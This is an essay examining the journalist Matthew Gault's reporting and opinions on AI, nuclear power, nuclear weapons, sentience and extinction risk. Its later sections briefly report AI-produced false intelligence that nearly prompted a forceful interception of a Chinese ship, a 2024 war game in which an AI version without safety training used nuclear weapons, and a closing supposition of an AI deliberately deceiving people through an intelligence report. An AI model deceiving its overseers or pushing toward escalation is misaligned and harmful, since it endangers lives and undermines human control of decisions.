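The residents' most persuasive complaint is that nobody asked them. Grasso acknowledged in the December 2025 letter that the first open house took place on the university's campus. When officials came to the Township in September 2026, the crowd laughed at a faculty director who talked about curing cancer. Gault, who worked from a video of the meeting, blamed the university for deepening the mistrust. Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026) was less sympathetic to the audience, which it said "cursed, harangued, and insulted" the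 panel while Ceccio tried to explain the project through the interruptions.

On November 19 the regents approved $785 million in construction costs, out of a total of $1.25 billion. The first building would cover 125,000 square feet, and the university says the site will never exceed 300,000. In *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*, Gault (2026) quoted several opponents and an electrician from the Township, who spoke for his union and welcomed more than 300 local jobs. Denise Ilitch, a regent, predicted that the project would do much good, even if some people could not feel it yet.

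The university added $5 million for the Ypsilanti area over five years. Township officials rejected the offer, saying *'We don't want your community benefits'* (Allnutt, 2026). They now plan to sue, according to *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026). Winters argues that the university has stretched its constitutional independence too far. Unlike the moratoriums, a ruling in the Township's favor would not expire before construction begins.

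### AI in nuclear power plants

Gault's two articles from late 2025 on civilian nuclear power also begin with the electricity that data centers need. Technology companies want new reactors to supply it and want AI to help get the reactors built. In a report for AI Now, Guerra and Khlaaf cite a forecast that generative AI will raise data centers' power demand by 160 percent by 2030, and say AI companies hope to get between five and 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028.

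In November, 404 Media's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants* described plans by Microsoft and the reactor maker Westinghouse to speed up construction. Much of the delay comes from licensing, the long process in which a company must show regulators that its plant won't endanger the public. Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 to make licensing faster.

The industry's reasons are practical. Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI* attributes the slowdown in reactor construction to complex approvals and building processes, and says early pilots of the two companies' AI platform saved significant time and money. A slow, expensive process is an obstacle to low-carbon power. But the companies selling the platform reported those savings themselves, and a quick safety analysis is only useful if it is correct.

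AI Now warned that unsafe use of AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe and turn the public against nuclear power, which would make it harder to cut carbon emissions. The risk depends partly on how carefully regulators check what the software produces. Veterans of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, told ProPublica that the Trump administration was limiting oversight in dangerous ways.

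On December 3, Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, presented a broader plan at a symposium in Vienna held by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under the plan, AI would help design reactors, speed up their licensing and help run them. It would use a "digital twin", a computer model that follows a working plant through its sensor readings, to detect small irregularities early and recommend responses. One of Bahran's slides gave a target of less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations".

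According to the headline of 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, the administration's top nuclear scientists think AI can replace humans in power plants. That goes further than the talk Gault quoted, in which Bahran spoke of software that recommends actions and said that humans would stay in the loop on design. The slide's figure is also hard to interpret, because it does not give the number of staff and a reactor running steadily needs few adjustments anyway. Still, if a plant hardly needs its operators from day to day, its owner has an obvious reason to employ fewer of them.

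Khlaaf told Gault that the plan was a concerted move away from keeping humans in the loop, and that other safety-critical industries insist on meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety expert who watched the talk in Vienna, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident. Gault presented them as separate sources and did not mention that they had written the AI Now report together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though both know the field well.

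Guerra also worries that if software handles routine operation, people may lose the know-how and safety culture they need when something goes wrong. This worry is harder to answer, because Bahran's target covers only normal operation, and operators matter most when a plant is not running normally.

Supporters of AI in the nuclear industry often cite a shortage of trained workers as the reason to use it. Trey Lauderdale, whose Nvidia-backed startup makes AI for nuclear companies, told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that the industry couldn't meet its goals without generative AI to extend its workforce. Axios described the aim as helping workers do more without replacing them. But the same shortage means fewer experienced engineers are available to catch the software's mistakes.

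## What does he himself think about AI?

Gault's articles mostly report what other people think about AI. His own views appear mainly in two essays he published on Angry Planet in 2025 and a few sentences in his later work. He called the earlier essay "early thoughts" and may have changed his mind since, but the positions he took are definite enough to test.

### Parrots and word calculators

In "All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace", Gault complained that the future had arrived but "the dream was poisoned". He wrote on Angry Planet that the thinking machines are everywhere but are "parrots and mirrors", not the vast alien intelligence people had imagined. He hoped for a world free of nuclear war and doubted that Silicon Valley's "word calculators" would be part of it. He put off a final judgment until he had answers to his questions.

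The parrot probably comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They called language models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. The phrase no longer describes well what the models can do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, so Claude had no existing proof to repeat. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's community declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his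 blog post about it an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and many people online scolded him for insulting the AI.

Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That may be right about this proof, but it doesn't show that AI is only a parrot, because OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

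The charge that AI is a parrot is easier to defend as a claim about understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, which these AI proofs have not done. But their standard is about what mathematicians should get out of a proof, so it leaves open what Claude understands, if anything. Settling 167-year-old problems is also not much like parroting.

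Gault's doubt about nuclear safety is separate from the question of the proof, because Lean could reject any faulty step in the proof and no one would be harmed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Advice in a nuclear crisis can't be tested that way, because no program can check whether the other side is bluffing, and a wrong answer could start a war before anyone finds the mistake.

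The American military has already had a scare of this kind. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but the intelligence was false. CNN first reported the incident, and Biddle (2026) recounts it in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could also speed up an escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A model that is better at mathematics won't necessarily be safer in either respect, and officials may check its work less.

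On the other hand, some uses of AI could make nuclear war less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, recommends starting with lower-risk jobs such as maintenance, helping to verify treaties and finding security flaws in software. Gault himself had raised the idea of using AI to help verify treaties, but much of that work would be sorting satellite images, which is not mainly a job for a language model. The search for software flaws may be the best counterexample to his doubt, because language models would do most of it.

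### The next Manhattan Project

The Department of Energy used the slogan "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. Gault's most direct objection is in the show notes for an episode with the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan. Gault and Fields wrote in *The US Government's AI Grand Bargain* that the Manhattan Project was a government program, whereas "salesmen and corporations" lead the work on AI.

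In "Which Way to Armageddon?" he relied more on Mallory Stewart, the former arms control official he had met in Chicago. She and many other experts there thought the comparison was faulty. She told him that weapons programs change but "it's not like the underlying capacity of the system itself evolves", as it does with AI. She also worried that racing and avoiding regulation would make AI's problems worse. Gault added on Angry Planet that calls to regulate AI like nuclear weapons miss the point of both technologies, though he may have been summarizing Stewart, since the sentence comes in the middle of his account of her views.

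Stewart's contrast works well for today's arsenal, in which a warhead does what it did 30 years ago, but less well for the period the slogan refers to, because officials in 1945 were also trying to govern something that kept getting more powerful. Ankit Panda, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists that one bomber with one bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and that within about 20 years countries had far more powerful thermonuclear weapons on intercontinental missiles.

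Panda was the guest on Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. His essay is more useful than either the slogan or a flat rejection of it, and he finds several lessons from nuclear weapons that apply to AI. Misperception, poor communication and bad incentives contributed heavily to the Cuban Missile Crisis, so even a well-designed AI can be dangerous in a careless organization. The United States screens the people who handle nuclear weapons for reliability, and Panda would extend that screening as AI enters command systems, partly because of reports that chatbots have changed how their users behave.

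The comparison fails on materials. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and inspectors can account for them by weight. Nobody can say how much computing power makes a dangerous AI, because data and training methods matter too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a trained model is also software, which people can copy indefinitely. Under the nonproliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Panda thinks an equivalent bargain for AI would be hard to find.

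He also doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment". It may spread gradually, as electricity did, which would leave the Department of Energy without a clear finish line. Even the atomic bomb gave the United States only a brief lead, since the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Gault still makes some nuclear comparisons. In the same essay he described a "dual arms race", one for AI and one for better nuclear weapons. The two ideas are compatible because governments can race in similar ways over very different technologies.

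### What General Butler felt

The Chicago meeting ended with a concert, at which the historian Alex Wellerstein read from a 1999 speech by General George Lee Butler. Butler was the last head of Strategic Air Command, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons. On his first day in the job, in January 1991, he saw the entire nuclear war plan for the first time in his 30-year career. It called for some 10,000 weapons to hit 12,500 targets almost at once. He decided to examine every target, because he didn't think the length of the list should make him feel less responsible for each one.

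Gault argued in "Which Way to Armageddon?" that no AI is capable of this "emotional revelation or sense of culpability". An AI could scan the list in an instant, he wrote on Angry Planet, but it "cannot reckon with the full horror" of the weapons. His argument assumes that reckoning with such a plan takes feeling and that machines have none. Gault did not state a conclusion, but presumably it is that people should not leave these judgments to a machine.

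The full speech supports Gault more strongly than the passage he quoted, because it also describes the action Butler then took. By his account in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, Butler cut the number of targets by 75 percent and withdrew his support for $40 billion of new weapons programs, none of which survived. He also recommended taking the bombers off alert for the first time in 30 years, and the president agreed.

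However, people with feelings had written that plan, and others had maintained it for decades. Butler blamed secrecy and the division of labor, since different groups handled different sections and he doubted that anyone had ever examined every target. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalls that the planners also counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation. Those are partly failures of information, and a machine that read every page and added up the dead might have exposed them sooner. Butler also denied having had an epiphany. His doubts had grown over the years, and he had the chance to act on them because he took command just as the Cold War was ending.

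Restraint can also work without feeling. Butler said that when a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, six of the seven safety devices on one bomb failed. The remaining device prevented an explosion, though it could not feel culpable. Similarly, in the 2024 war games, the ordinary GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon, while a version without its safety training did.

The best reply to these objections is to base the argument on responsibility instead of feeling. A safety device guards against dangers its designers foresaw, but officers had produced the war plan by doing their jobs, not through a malfunction. Butler asked whether the job itself was defensible, and he had the rank to change it and answer for the result. Engineers could train a model to list objections to a war plan, perhaps better ones than Butler's, but nobody could hold the model to account for keeping quiet.

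That reply also shows that a human in the loop can do little without time. Butler needed three months to become convinced that the plan was irresponsible and three years to go through the targets. Every month he also practiced advising the president during a nuclear attack, and in those exercises the president had at most 12 minutes to decide, too little time to examine 12,500 targets. Gault's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to give leaders more time as to keep a human in the loop. The laureates' declaration also requested more time for leaders. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting similarly said that slow diplomacy through human channels can calm a crisis.

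### Why leaders want it

Gault ended the essay by questioning the motives of officials who say the country needs nuclear weapons for safety and AI to stay competitive. He thinks many of them "see both technologies as a path to giving them greater power". He presented this as close to what Stewart had said, but in the remark he quoted, she was discussing how to warn an audience that hopes AI will make it more powerful. Gault extended the point to nuclear weapons himself.

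Some evidence supports Gault's claim. The Energy Department's slogan is about winning, and Butler blamed the size of the Cold War arsenals on "ego and power, and turf and dollars" as much as on theories of deterrence. But he listed fear first. A frightened government and an ambitious one may buy the same weapons, so their motives can't be inferred from what they buy. The motive matters for policy because a frightened government might accept verifiable limits on both sides, while one that wants to dominate would look for ways around them. Butler is also a counterexample, since he recommended abolishing his own command. Gault says only "many," which allows for exceptions like him but also makes the claim hard to disprove.

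### Sentience

In June 2026 Gault wrote about a paper by Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft who had built a tiny neural network inside a 1999 strategy game. His article, *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'* (Gault, 2026), opens with a similar argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared taking chatbot consciousness seriously to wondering whether a Word document wakes up each time someone opens it.

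De Wynter used the game's map editor to make a NAND gate, a basic logic component whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates, engineers can build any digital computer. He also made a one-bit perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which sorts inputs into two groups. Goats moving along tracks carry the signals. So a big enough map could, in principle, run a chatbot. Anyone who thinks the chatbot's calculations make it conscious would have to think the same about the goats.

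Gault was plainly sympathetic. "If you're looking for human-like traits, you will tend to find them", he wrote, and he suggested that the goats might lead readers to reconsider Anthropic's assertion that Claude has a "constitution" and experiences anxiety. The constitution is a poor example because it is a document of principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, which exists whether or not Claude feels anything.

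He also overstated the experiment when he wrote that de Wynter had built a large language model in the game. De Wynter had built a one-bit perceptron, which is about as close to Claude as a single nerve cell is to a brain, and nobody expects one nerve cell to be conscious. Even for a full-sized model, the argument depends on readers finding the conclusion absurd. A philosopher who believes that the right calculations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out, can accept that conclusion.

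De Wynter's aim was narrower. He told Gault he wanted to show that "we anthropomorphise too readily", and he had found that 57 percent of 315 recent computer science papers began by assuming language models have human-like traits. The experiment supports him, because the impression of a mind fades once the chat window is removed.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a useful standard in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023): anyone who thinks language models are conscious should name a feature of the models that makes consciousness probable in anything that has it. A model's statements about its own consciousness are a weak candidate for that feature, since different runs in one test produced both "Yes, I'm not sentient" and "Well, I am sentient". This inconsistency is a good reason to distrust what chatbots say about themselves, as Gault does, but it doesn't prove his flat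 statement in the Butler passage that AI is incapable of such feelings.

### Extinction

Gault has given no estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and no timeline for when AI might surpass people. He came closest to the subject in a March 2025 episode of Angry Planet, *The Cult of Rationalism in Silicon Valley*, with the journalist Max Read. The show notes say that many people who design American technology "believe some deeply weird shit". They list Yudkowsky and the dangers of AI alongside the Zizians, a violent group that grew out of the Rationalist movement, and tell listeners to follow the money. But they also link to Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a shutdown of AI development. The notes represent the show, and Read's opinions in the episode are his own.

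Treating the fear as a subculture's belief doesn't show that it is wrong, and by 2026 the fear was common inside AI companies. Biddle quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, as saying the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's, agreed and put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

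Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a nuclear comparison of his own. He likened news of the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that might soon go further. The comparison assumes a good deal, since physicists know that more enrichment produces bomb material but nobody has shown that skill at mathematics leads to catastrophe. Still, talk of extinction is much easier to dismiss if language models are parrots, and the proof is strong evidence that they are more capable than that.

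Gault takes AI's dangers seriously. In "Which Way to Armageddon?" he called it "what might become the world's most dangerous technology". But he worries mostly about what people will do with it. The notes for Angry Planet's episode on Microsoft's AI in Gaza list "Matthew's vision of a hellish automated future" just after "Blaming AI for human sins". Biddle argues more explicitly that fear of rogue AI has distracted the public from the Pentagon, where an analyst and a chatbot nearly caused a clash with China. But fear of rogue AI is compatible with fear of how people will use it, since an AI that deceived people on purpose could do it through the same kind of intelligence report.
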